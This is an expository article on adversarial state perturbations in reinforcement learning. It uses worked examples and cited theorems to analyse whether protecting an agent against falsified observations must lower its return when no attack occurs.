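# Whether robustness to state perturbations must cost nominal return in reinforcement learning

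## The setting, and what a cost in nominal return means

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns from experience which actions bring it the most reward. The agent acts on observations such as camera frames, joint angles or position readings. Slightly falsifying these observations can make an agent that normally does well fail badly. Researchers have built defences against this, but the defended agents have often earned less reward than undefended ones when nobody was interfering. Some researchers think robustness requires this loss, while others attribute it to a fault in how the agents learn. The two groups do not always mean the same loss, so this section starts with definitions.

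### An agent that sees the true state

The standard model of such an agent is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

Suppose a car is waiting to leave a road from one of three positions, numbered 0, 1 and 2, spaced one metre apart across the road. The exit is on the left at position 0 and on the right at position 2. Turning into the exit earns a reward of 1, turning the other way earns nothing, and either turn ends the episode. Position 1 is a traffic island, where no episode starts and no turn earns anything. The car gets its position only from a sensor, which for now is accurate.

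A policy π is a rule for acting, where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a when it reads s. The nominal return of a policy from state s is the discounted reward it earns on average when its readings are true:

$$V(\pi, s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\; a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\right]$$

The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35 per cent as much as the same reward now. For a fixed policy π, V(π, s) as a function of s is the policy's value function. If episodes begin in state s with probability μ(s), then V(π, μ) is the average of V(π, s) over μ.

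To find a good policy it helps to give values to actions as well as states. Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and it satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, in which b ranges over the actions open to the agent in the next state:

$$Q^{*}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{b} Q^{*}(s',b) \Big]$$

For the car at position 0, Q* is 1 for the left turn and 0 for the right. An action that gave zero immediate reward and put the car at position 0 one step later would have a Q* of γ. In each state, the Bellman optimal policy takes the action with the highest Q*.

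A policy could in principle be best for one start distribution and poor for another. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) calls a policy "optimal" if it is best for a given start distribution and "uniformly optimal" if it is best for all of them. He proves that an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a uniformly optimal policy that needs no memory or randomness, and that policies with memory cannot beat it. The proof works because the agent can choose its action in each state separately, so its action at position 0 doesn't limit its action at position 2.

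### An agent that sees what an attacker shows it

Attacks on observations came before any theory of them. The theory begins with *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which defined the state-adversarial MDP, or SA-MDP. At each step the environment is in a true state s. An attacker who knows s picks an observation ŝ from a set B(s), the perturbation set. The agent sees only ŝ and draws its action from π(· | ŝ). The reward and the next state depend only on that action and the true s. In the paper's illustration, a car drives into a wall because it plans its route from a GPS reading that differs from its true position.

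The perturbation set B(s) keeps the problem from becoming trivial by limiting what the attacker can show the agent. Without a limit, the observations would carry no information. Usually B(s) contains every point within some distance ε of s, where ε is the attacker's budget. In the continuous tasks in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026), for example, the attacker can shift each coordinate of the observation by up to ε. The attacker need not be a person, since Zhang and colleagues also meant the model to cover the worst case of ordinary measurement error.

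Two similar models are easy to confuse with this one. In a robust MDP, the main subject of Grand-Clément's notes, the transition probabilities are uncertain but the agent sees the true state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent sees imperfect observations, but they are drawn with fixed probabilities rather than chosen to do the most harm to the policy in use.

Write ν for an attacker, a rule that turns each true state s into an observation ν(s) in B(s). The worst-case return of a policy is

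$$W(\pi, s) = \min_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\; a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t))\right]$$

and W(π, μ) is again the average over the start distribution.

That minimum runs over every possible attacker, which sounds hopeless to compute. It is in fact a standard problem. Once the policy is fixed, the agent reacts to each observation with known probabilities, so from the attacker's side the agent is just another part of the environment. The attacker's states are the true states, its actions are the observations in B(s), and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed:

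$$\hat{R}(s,\hat{s}) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\,R(s,a), \qquad \hat{p}(s' \mid s,\hat{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\,p(s' \mid s,a)$$

These are the ingredients of an ordinary MDP. (In their proof Zhang and colleagues let the attacker choose any state as an observation and attach a large penalty to those outside B(s), so that the best attacker never uses them.) Everything true of ordinary MDPs now holds for the attacker. Against a fixed memoryless policy, one deterministic attacker without memory does the most damage from every state at once. The worst-case return also obeys a Bellman equation of its own,

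$$W(\pi,s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, W(\pi,s') \Big]$$

and applying the right-hand side over and over, from any first guess, converges to W. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, extend the construction to attackers who can also tamper with states, actions and rewards, and show that the best attack takes only polynomial time to compute.

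For agents too large to solve exactly, the same fact means the attacker can be trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, against a standard agent controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The agent scored 7117 without an attack, 489 under the strongest earlier attack, and −660 under the trained attacker. Scores under attack are upper bounds on the worst-case return, because a better attacker might push the score lower. A defence that looks strong against earlier attacks may therefore score well partly because those attacks are weak.

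Such failures can occur even when the policy is exactly optimal, so the neural network is not always the cause. Zhang and colleagues computed the exact optimal policy for a small gridworld, then let an attacker shift the observed position by one cell. The agent had always reached its target without the attack, but now it repeatedly ran into a trap. Venkatesh and colleagues make the general point that even when Q* is accurate, an attacker can pick an observation whose best action is a poor one in the true state.

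The agent's problem is harder than the attacker's. Zhang and colleagues show in the 2021 paper that an agent facing an attacker with a fixed policy faces a POMDP, and good policies for POMDPs usually need memory. When the attacker adapts to the agent's policy, McMahan and colleagues prove that even an approximately best defence is NP-hard to find in general, so no efficient method for all cases is known. The difficulty is that the agent must respond to a reading ŝ in the same way in every true state whose perturbation set contains ŝ, so it can't choose its action separately for each state. Two true states are confusable if an attacker can make them look the same. With a budget of one metre, positions 0 and 2 on the road are confusable, since the attacker can change either reading to 1.

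### Four questions and two kinds of loss

Arguments about whether robustness "costs performance" run together four questions:

- Does an optimal robust policy exist, that is, a policy whose worst-case return is at least that of every other policy from every state at once?
- Must an agent with the best possible protection give up return on the days when nobody attacks?
- Does even the best-protected agent earn less under attack than an agent could earn without one?
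- Does training actually find a policy that is good both with and without an attacker?

The middle two need numbers. Let W*(μ) be the highest worst-case return that any policy achieves for start distribution μ. Then

$$\text{nominal cost}(\mu) = \max_{\pi} V(\pi,\mu) \;-\; \max_{\pi:\, W(\pi,\mu) = W^{*}(\mu)} V(\pi,\mu)$$

$$\text{attack loss}(\mu) = \max_{\pi} V(\pi,\mu) \;-\; W^{*}(\mu)$$

The nominal cost is the difference in return, on true observations, between the best policy overall and the best policy with full protection. The attack loss is the difference between the best return achievable without an attacker and the best achievable with one. Neither is the drop that a particular agent suffers under attack. The gridworld agent lost everything, but another policy might have lost little.

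The nominal cost is well defined only if some policy reaches W*(μ). *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a fixed start distribution, such a policy always exists in finite problems where the agent and attacker may both use memory, even if no policy is best from every state.

The two losses are related whenever s itself belongs to B(s). The attacker is then free to leave the observation alone, and so the worst-case return of a policy can never exceed its nominal return. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest nominal return among those that reach W*(μ). Then

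$$W^{*}(\mu) = W(\hat{\pi},\mu) \;\le\; V(\hat{\pi},\mu) \;\le\; \max_{\pi} V(\pi,\mu)$$

and subtracting each term from the last gives

$$0 \;\le\; \text{nominal cost}(\mu) \;\le\; \text{attack loss}(\mu)$$

If the attack loss is zero, the nominal cost is zero too, provided that B(s) contains s. Every ε-ball meets this condition, but the general definition of an SA-MDP does not require it, and the result can fail without it. Suppose an attacker had to report position 0 as 2 and position 2 as 0. A car that turned left on reading 2 and right on reading 0 would have an attack loss of 0. With a truthful sensor it would take the wrong turn every time, for a nominal cost of 1.

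The converse fails even with ordinary ε-balls. Suppose the car starts at position 0 or position 2 with equal probability, and the attacker has a budget of one metre. With true readings the best return is 1. The attacker can make the sensor show 1 in both cases. If the car turns left with probability q on reading 1, it then earns at most q from position 0 and at most 1 − q from position 2, so no policy averages more than 1/2 under attack. The policy "left on 0, right on 2, toss a coin on 1" reaches that 1/2 and still earns the full 1 when nobody attacks, so the attack loss is 1/2 and the nominal cost is zero. The car is never actually on the traffic island, so a reading of 1 occurs only under attack, and the car's response to it doesn't affect the nominal return.

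With a budget of two metres, the attacker can show any of the three readings from either starting position. Under attack, the car earns its lowest probability of turning left over the three readings from position 0, and one minus its highest from position 2. The average reaches 1/2 only if all three probabilities are equal, so the car must ignore its sensor. Such a car earns 1/2 with or without an attacker. The attack loss has not changed, but the nominal cost has risen from 0 to 1/2.

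| Attacker's budget | Best nominal return | Best worst-case return | Attack loss | Nominal cost | Does an optimal robust policy exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 m | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | no |
| 2 m | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | no |

The last column follows from the same arithmetic. A car that always turns left is safe from position 0 and earns nothing from position 2, and a car that always turns right does the opposite. No single policy does as well as the first car from position 0 and as well as the second from position 2. At one metre, therefore, no optimal robust policy exists, but robustness does not reduce nominal return. A proof that optimal robust policies can fail to exist does not by itself show that robustness lowers nominal return.

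Training is a separate matter, because an algorithm can miss a good policy that exists. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary training with training against the strongest attacker on four simulated robots. The robustly trained agents earned 32 to 72 per cent less return when nobody attacked. This gap equals the nominal cost only if both kinds of training found the best policies available to them. If robust training got stuck on a worse policy, the gap also reflects the algorithm's failure to find a better one.

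### The two positions

One view is that robustness and return conflict. It goes back to the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, who proved that an optimal robust policy does not always exist. The trade-off in their theorem is between the values of different states, and they reported that their defence improved returns in several environments even with no attacker present. Later work still took the theorem as a sign of conflict and looked for a compromise between robust and optimal policies. Recent work also supports this view. Kaplowitz and colleagues extend the non-existence result to agents with memory, and Venkatesh and colleagues found on a small grid that choosing actions by their worst case makes an agent overly cautious when there is no attacker.

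Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) take the opposing view in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*. They prove that the Bellman optimal policy is also the optimal robust policy if no permitted perturbation changes which actions are optimal. They argue that exceptions to this consistency assumption are rare in complex tasks, and attribute the fragility of trained agents to the training objective, which keeps violations of the Bellman equation small on average but allows a few large ones. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) restate the result by building the assumption into the definition of the attacker, and conclude that robustness "does not necessarily compromise" performance when there is no attacker. The later study of the four simulated robots, by an overlapping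 group of authors, maintains that this is possible in principle but acknowledges that training against strong attackers often fails to achieve it in practice.

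## The three-state example in which no policy is best from every state

In the road example with a one-metre budget, no optimal robust policy existed, but full protection did not reduce nominal return. Zhang and colleagues used a different example to prove that an optimal robust policy does not always exist. In their example, episodes never end and each action also determines where the agent goes next. How much nominal return the agent must give up there depends on its starting state, whether it knows that state, and whether it has a memory.

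### The states, the rewards and a misprint

The agent moves among three states, S1, S2 and S3, and has two actions, A1 and A2. A1 keeps it where it is. A2 moves it from S1 to S2, from S2 to S3, or from S3 to S1. It earns 1 for leaving S1, and 1 for each step it stays in S2 or S3.

| True state | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | stay, earn 0 | go to S2, earn 1 |
| S2 | stay, earn 1 | go to S3, earn 0 |
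| S3 | stay, earn 1 | go to S1, earn 0 |

The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and no policy can earn more than that. The attacker may show the agent any of the three states at any time, so the agent can mistake any state for any other.

The transition list in the paper's appendix does not match this table. It swaps the two actions in S2 and has A1 lead from S3 to S2. These must be misprints, because under the printed list an agent that always played A1 would earn nothing from S2, but Zhang and colleagues report 100. This table reproduces every value they report. It also agrees with Kaplowitz and colleagues, who reuse the example and say that A1 keeps the agent in S3.

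### What the simplest policies earn

The Bellman optimal policy plays A2 in S1 and A1 in the other two states. Without an attacker it earns 1 at every step, so its nominal return is 100 from every state. An attacker can cut this to zero by showing S2 when the agent is in S1, and S1 when the agent is in S2 or S3. The agent then stays in S1 and leaves S2 and S3, which is the opposite of what it should do.

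The size of this loss is hard to guess from Q*. In each state the better action has a Q* of 100 and the worse one has 99. Q* is the expected return if the agent acts optimally from the next step on, so the difference of 1 is the loss from a single mistake. But the attacker can force a mistake at every step, which lowers the discounted return by a total of 100.

Suppose instead that the agent tosses a coin at every step, whatever it sees. It earns 1/2 per step on average, or 50 in total, from any state. The attacker can do nothing about this, since no reading changes what the agent does. (Zhang and colleagues present it as an extreme case of a bound, proved in the same paper, on what an attack can cost a policy that reacts little to perturbations.)

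The agent has eight deterministic policies without memory, one for each way of assigning an action to each of the three readings. Six of them, including the Bellman optimal policy, play A1 on some reading and A2 on another. All six earn nothing under attack, because the attacker shows the reading that triggers A1 whenever the agent is in S1 and the reading that triggers A2 whenever it is in S2 or S3.

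The other two ignore their readings. Always playing A1 earns 0 from S1 and 100 from S2 or S3. Always playing A2 takes the agent round the cycle, with a reward every third step. From S1 this comes to

$$1 + \gamma^3 + \gamma^6 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^3} \approx 33.67$$

From S3 the first reward arrives one step later, and from S2 two steps later, which gives 33.33 and 33.00.

| Policy | Nominal return from S1, S2, S3 | Worst-case return from S1, S2, S3 |
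|---|---|---|
| Bellman optimal | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Coin flip | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Always A1 | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always A2 | 33.67, 33.00, 33.33 | 33.67, 33.00, 33.33 |

### The two theorems

For every randomised policy in an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy does at least as well from every state. Zhang and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that this can fail in an SA-MDP. The coin flip has a worst-case return of 50 from all three states. The only deterministic policy that reaches 50 from even one state is always playing A1, and it earns 0 from S1, so no deterministic policy matches the coin flip from every state. Always playing A1 does better than the coin flip from S2 and S3, however, where it earns 100.

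In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) had already included randomised policies in the search to make up for an agent's incomplete observations of its state. They also defined the value of a distribution over states, instead of seeking the best result from each state separately.

By Theorem 4, an SA-MDP may have no optimal robust policy, even among randomised policies. In this example, an optimal robust policy would have to earn 100 from S2, because always playing A1 does. To earn 100, it must collect a reward of 1 at every step, against every attacker. The attacker can show any of the three readings in S2, so the policy must play A1 with certainty on all three. But always playing A1 earns 0 from S1, where the coin flip earns 50, so no policy is best from all three states.

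Zhang and colleagues proved both theorems for policies without memory, and suggested policies with memory as a subject for later work.

### The cost to an agent without memory

Theorem 4 does not determine how much nominal return an agent must give up for protection, because that depends on the start distribution. Starting from S2 or S3, it gives up nothing, since always playing A1 earns 100 with or without an attacker. The loss from S1 is harder to work out because the coin flip, though enough for the proofs, is not the best protection from that state.

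Suppose a policy plays A1 with probability p₁ when it observes S1, p₂ when it observes S2 and p₃ when it observes S3. An attacker who shows the agent S1 at every step makes it play A1 with probability p₁ in every state, and showing only S2 or only S3 does the same with p₂ or p₃. The policy's worst-case return therefore cannot exceed the return from playing A1 with any one of these probabilities in every state. So the search for the highest worst-case return only has to cover policies that ignore their observations, and a single number p, the probability of playing A1, describes each of them.

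Write q = 1 − p for the probability of A2, and V₁, V₂ and V₃ for the returns from the three states. Then

$$V_1 = q + \gamma(pV_1 + qV_2), \qquad V_2 = p + \gamma(pV_2 + qV_3), \qquad V_3 = p + \gamma(pV_3 + qV_1)$$

Moving the terms in pV to the left and dividing by 1 − γp gives

$$V_1 = \frac{q}{1-\gamma p} + rV_2, \qquad V_2 = \frac{p}{1-\gamma p} + rV_3, \qquad V_3 = \frac{p}{1-\gamma p} + rV_1, \qquad r = \frac{\gamma q}{1-\gamma p}$$

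Here r is the average discount on rewards that begin once the agent has left its current state. It is close to 1 if the agent leaves soon and close to 0 if it lingers. Substituting the third equation into the second and the second into the first, and using the identity (1 − γp)(1 − r) = 1 − γ, gives

$$V_1 = \frac{q + p\,(r + r^2)}{(1-\gamma)(1 + r + r^2)}$$

For example, when p = 0.9, r is 0.099/0.109, or about 0.908, and r² is about 0.825. The numerator is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.733 = 1.660, the denominator is 0.01 × 2.733 = 0.02733, and the return from S1 is about 60.7. The same method gives the other entries below.

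| Probability of A1 | Return from S1 | Return from S2 | Return from S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 42.8 | 85.1 | 71.1 |
| 0.95 | 59.3 | 70.3 | 65.3 |
| 0.90 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| 0.80 | 59.0 | 61.0 | 60.0 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |

The return from S1 has a single peak of about 60.7, reached when the agent plays A1 with a probability of about 0.90. It then spends about ten steps in each state. Playing A2 less often keeps the agent in S1 too long, while playing it more often makes it leave S2 and S3 too soon and return to S1. From S1, the best deterministic policy earns only 33.7, so randomising is better. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) contains a similar problem, with three states, two actions and an observation that never changes. The best fixed policy there chooses one of the actions with a probability of about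 0.39.

Because there is only one peak, a policy has a worst-case return of 60.7 from S1 only if p₁, p₂ and p₃ all equal that best probability. Every fully protected policy therefore uses the same action probabilities whatever state it observes, and its return is also 60.7 without an attacker. The nominal cost from S1 is 100 − 60.7, or about 39, and the attack loss is the same.

On the road with a one-metre budget, the car lost no nominal return because it tossed its coin only on a reading that never occurred without an attack. In the three-state example, every reading the attacker might use also occurs in normal operation, so the agent can't act cautiously on any of them without also doing so when there is no attack.

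A longer horizon reduces the loss in nominal return but does not remove it. From S1, the loss is about 48 per cent of the best nominal return with a discount factor of 0.9 and 39 per cent with 0.99. It approaches one third as the discount factor approaches 1.

### An agent that can count its steps

An agent without memory does badly from S1 because it cannot tell whether it has already left. If the agent can count its steps and knows that it starts in S1, it can play A2 once and A1 from then on. The first action earns 1 and takes it to S2, where it earns 1 at every later step, for a total of 100. The agent never uses its readings, so the attacker cannot interfere. The loss in nominal return from S1 falls from 39 to zero.

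An agent could also find this plan by tracking which states it might be in. Venkatesh and colleagues test a rule of this kind, which Sun and Zheng had proposed earlier. The agent keeps a list of the true states consistent with its history, finds each action's lowest value across the list, and picks the action whose lowest value is highest. If it uses Q* and its list starts with only S1, it plays A2, replaces S1 with S2, and then plays A1 forever. But in the experiments by Venkatesh and colleagues, the list starts with every state. Here that list would never get shorter, because the readings rule out no states and neither action leads from two different states to the same one. The lowest value is 99 for both actions, so the rule could not choose between them.

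With memory, an agent that knows its start state loses no return from any of the three states. But no single policy is best from all three. The plan for S1 earns 100 from S1 and 99 from S2, but it earns nothing from S3, because it uses A2 only once, which takes the agent to S1, where it stays.

Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that no policy is best from every state. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from S3 and at least 50 from S1. To earn anything from S1 when the readings are true, it must at some point play A2 after seeing only S1 and playing only A1. An attacker can produce the same history when the agent starts in S3 by showing it S1 at every step. The agent will then eventually play A2 in S3, earn nothing on that step, and finish with less than 100.

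Memory does not help if the agent is equally likely to start in each of the three states and does not know which one it is in. The attacker can show it a sequence of readings fixed in advance, which tells it nothing about the true state. A1 leaves the agent where it is and A2 moves it round the cycle, so all three states remain equally likely after any series of actions. At each step, A1 earns a reward in two of the three states and A2 in only one, so the best plan is to play A1 every time, for an average return of 66.7. Because the attacker could have fixed any sequence, the agent can guarantee this average only by playing A1 whatever it sees. It then also earns 66.7 without an attacker, so robustness lowers its nominal return by 33.3, with or without memory.

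| Start | Memory | Best nominal return | Best worst-case return | Nominal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2 or S3, known | not needed | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| S1, known | no | 100 | 60.7 | 39.3 |
| S1, known | yes | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| All three equally likely | makes no difference | 100 | 66.7 | 33.3 |

The last row assumes that the agent does not see its rewards while it acts, as in the game that Kaplowitz and colleagues analyse. If it could see and remember them, it would play A1 first. If it earned nothing, it would know that it was in S1 and would leave on the next step. The loss in nominal return would then shrink from 33.3 to 0.33.

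### Which conflict the example demonstrates

*What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) extends Theorem 4 to several agents acting together, and the trade-off that Zhang and colleagues describe between the values of different states reappears there. The trade-off is between start states, because whatever makes an agent safe when it starts in S1 makes it do worse when it starts in S2 or S3. Such trade-offs can arise even when nobody falsifies the observations. Grand-Clément gives a robust MDP in which no policy that is optimal when starting in one particular state is also optimal when the start is equally likely to be either of two states.

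Some later summaries change what the theorem claims. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026), a paper on protecting language models, gives the result as "Optimal policies must be history-dependent or randomized" and concludes that static guardrails cannot guarantee robustness. Zhang and colleagues proved that even randomising may not produce an optimal robust policy, and Kaplowitz and colleagues proved that adding memory may not either. A policy also doesn't have to adapt to be robust. Always playing A1 is a static policy, and no attacker can lower its return from any state, although it earns nothing from S1 even without an attack.

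Li and colleagues (2024) instead take the possible absence of an optimal robust policy as "indicating a potential conflict between robustness and optimal policy". They make the same inference in the slides for their conference talk, directly below the non-existence result. The "optimal" policy here is the one with the highest nominal return, so the supposed conflict is that robustness lowers nominal return. Theorem 4 does not address whether it does.

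The agent with memory is the clearest counterexample to the inference. It has no optimal robust policy, but it gives up no nominal return from any state when it knows where it starts. The Bellman optimal policy earns 100 without an attack and 0 with one, while the coin flip earns 50 either way. Comparing only these two policies overstates how much nominal return robustness must sacrifice. An agent starting in S2 can earn 100 with or without an attack, and one starting in S1 can earn 60.7 without any memory.

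Still, two cases in the example support a conflict between robustness and nominal return. An agent without memory gives up 39 from S1, and an agent that doesn't know where it starts gives up 33 even if it remembers everything it has seen. In both cases the agent passes through states that require different actions, or might be in any of them, and can't reliably tell them apart. Protecting against perturbations therefore lowers its nominal return, whether or not a policy is required to be best from every state.

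Li and colleagues do not think the conflict matters much in practice. In papers from 2024 and 2025, they argue that only a few exceptional states lack an optimal robust policy. That wording is awkward, because each state in this example has a best policy, but no single policy is best from all three. The states they set aside are those that break their consistency assumption. All three states here break it, since A2 is optimal in S1 and A1 is optimal in the other two.

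## How start state and memory change the answer

Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that an optimal robust policy may not exist for agents without memory if one policy must be best from every state. If the start distribution is fixed instead, a best policy exists in every finite problem. Giving the agent memory does not have the same effect. Memory improves the protection an agent can get, but it can either reduce or increase the nominal return lost to robustness.

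### A best policy for a fixed start distribution

Kaplowitz and colleagues treat the problem as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker loses whatever the agent earns. Both sides may randomise and may remember everything they have seen and done. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. With finitely many states, actions and observations and a fixed start distribution μ, a policy has the highest possible worst-case return exactly when it is the agent's half of a Nash equilibrium, and at least one such policy exists (Lemma 2.1).

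The proof starts with episodes of limited length. The agent then has finitely many complete plans, each of which lists an action for every history it could meet, and so does the attacker. Write J(π, ν) for the expected return from μ when the agent uses π and the attacker uses ν. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that, if each side may draw its plan at random,

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\nu} J(\pi,\nu) \;=\; \min_{\nu}\max_{\pi} J(\pi,\nu)$$

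The left-hand side is W*(μ), the best worst-case return. The equation means that neither player gains from learning the other's strategy before choosing its own. Because both players remember their own past, each can randomise one step at a time instead of picking a whole plan at random at the start.

For endless episodes, the proof relies on discounting. If no reward is larger than 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, rewards after the thousandth step change the return by at most 0.0043. A sequence of solutions to longer and longer games therefore converges to a solution of the endless game.

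Agents without memory also have a best policy for a fixed start distribution. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* proves this for teams of agents that share a reward, each with its own attacker. Since a team may have no equilibrium that holds from every state, the paper proposes a weaker goal, the "robust agent policy", which maximises the worst-case return averaged over the start distribution. Such a policy always exists in finite problems, because a small change in the action probabilities changes this average only slightly and the possible probabilities form a closed and bounded set.

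The best policy still depends on μ. In the three-state example, always playing A1 is best if all three start states are equally likely, but its return is zero if the episode begins in S1.

Comparing the best returns for different start distributions also shows whether a single policy could be best from every state. Take any μ that gives every state a positive probability, and let W*(s) be the best worst-case return from s alone. The attacker knows where the episode starts, so W(π, μ) is simply the average of the policy's worst-case returns from the individual states. An optimal robust policy therefore exists exactly when

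$$W^{*}(\mu) = \sum_{s}\mu(s)\,W^{*}(s)$$

If the two sides are equal, a policy that achieves the left-hand side must achieve W*(s) from every state, because it can't exceed W*(s) in one state to make up for a shortfall in another. In the three-state example with memory and equally likely starts, the left-hand side is 66.7 and the right-hand side is 100. The difference is the return the agent loses under attack because it doesn't know where it started.

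### Why memory does not remove the dependence on the start

In the three-state example, no policy is best from every state, even if the agent remembers its whole history. This is Theorem 2.2 of Kaplowitz and colleagues, and it answers the question Zhang and colleagues had left open. Longer memory does not help there because the agent remembers only its own actions and the readings the attacker chose to show it.

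The result would change if the attacker had to show the first state truthfully, even if it could falsify every later reading. An agent with memory could then play A2 once and A1 from then on if it started in S1, and A1 throughout if it started in S2 or S3. It would earn 100 from every start state, with or without an attack. More generally, an agent that learns and remembers its start state can follow the best plan for that state, so a single policy can be best from every start state. An agent without memory could not do this, because it would have forgotten the first reading by the next step.

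### What memory is worth to the agent and to the attacker

An agent with memory can always ignore it, so memory never lowers the agent's best worst-case return or increases the attack loss. If the agent has no memory, the attacker gains nothing from having it, because showing the agent one fixed observation for each true state already does the most damage. If the agent has memory, memory can help the attacker too.

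Kaplowitz and colleagues built a game with four states to measure this. The agent always sees the starting state correctly and chooses one of two routes from it. Route 1 leads to state Y or Z with equal probability, and route 2 leads to X or Y with equal probability. (The letters replace the paper's numbered states.) The agent then receives a reading, chooses a final action and collects the only reward of the episode.

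| True state | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C | Readings the attacker can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | −2 | 0 | X or Y |
| Y | −1 | 2 | −1 | Y or Z |
| Z | −2 | −2 | 0 | Z or X |

With true readings the agent earns 2 in Y and 0 in the other states, which averages 1 on either route.

An attacker with memory can make the readings useless by always showing Z after route 1 and Y after route 2. The agent's best reply is B, which earns 2 half the time and −2 half the time, for an average of 0. The agent can guarantee that average by playing B whatever it sees, so the value of the game is 0 when both sides have memory.

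An attacker without memory cannot do the same, because in state Y it would have to show Z after route 1 and Y after route 2, and it does not remember which route the agent took. The best it can do in Y is show Y or Z with equal probability, and the agent can then earn 0.25.

An agent with memory can guarantee an average return of 0.25 against any attacker without memory. It picks route 1 or route 2 with equal probability. After route 1, it plays B on reading Y and C on anything else. After route 2, it plays B on reading Z and A on anything else. If the attacker shows Y in state Y with probability q, the agent earns 1.5q − 0.5 on average after route 1 and 1 − 1.5q after route 2. These average to 0.25 for every q. The plan needs memory because the right response to a reading depends on the route.

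Kaplowitz and colleagues report a value of 0.25 when neither side has memory. In their calculation, the attacker commits to a rule first and the agent replies to it. For the worst-case return, the attacker instead replies to the agent's policy, and an agent without memory can then guarantee only 0. The agent policy they list with the 0.25 takes route 1 and then plays A on reading X, B on Y and C on Z. An attacker who knew this policy could reduce its return to −1.5 by showing Z in state Y and X in state Z.

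| Agent's memory | Attacker's memory | Return the agent can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 |
| no | yes | 0 |
| yes | no | 0.25 |
| yes | yes | 0 |

The drop from 0.25 to 0 is therefore due to the attacker's memory. Memory did not make the agent worse off.

In this game, the attack loss is 1, since the attacker can reduce the agent's average return from 1 to 0, but the nominal cost is zero. An agent can take route 2, then play A on reading X and B on any other reading. With true readings, it earns the full 1. Under the worst attack, it earns −2 in X and 2 in Y, for an average of 0, which is the best guarantee available.

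The solver that Kaplowitz and colleagues used found a different policy with the same guarantee. It takes route 1 and then plays B, so it also averages 0 when the readings are true. An algorithm that maximises only the worst-case return may find either policy. If it finds the second, the agent loses nominal return without gaining any protection.

In the three-state example starting from S1, memory reduced the loss of nominal return from 39 to zero, but memory can also increase this loss. Suppose an agent must choose between two undiscounted tasks. The first is the road with a one-metre budget, which has a nominal return of 1 and a best worst-case return of 1/2. The second is a corridor where the agent earns 0.6 if it turns left and then right, and nothing otherwise. The attacker can make the two turns look alike.

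Without memory, the agent can guarantee at most a 1/4 chance of making both turns correctly, which is worth 0.15. The best-protected agent therefore chooses the road and gives up no nominal return. With memory, the agent can count its turns and earn 0.6 in the corridor whatever the attacker shows. The corridor now offers better protection, so the best-protected agent chooses it. This reduces the attack loss from 0.5 to 0.4 but gives up 0.4 of nominal return.

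In larger problems, most of the evidence about memory comes from tests against particular attackers. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues went back to the gridworld where an attacker had driven the optimal agent into a trap. They solved for the best policy with memory against that same attacker, and a controller with only eight internal states got a nearly perfect score. The attacker could not adapt to the new controller, so this score is not a worst-case return.

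In another experiment, agents learned to control four simulated robots, with training alternating between the agent and a learned attacker. Some agents used an ordinary neural network that receives only the current reading, while others used an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next.

| Robot | No attack, without memory | No attack, with memory | Strongest attack, without memory | Strongest attack, with memory |
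|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2559 | 3487 | 976 | 1224 |
| Walker2d | 3138 | 3920 | 2213 | 3219 |
| Ant | 4894 | 5612 | 33 | 716 |
| HalfCheetah | 5417 | 5766 | 2170 | 2485 |

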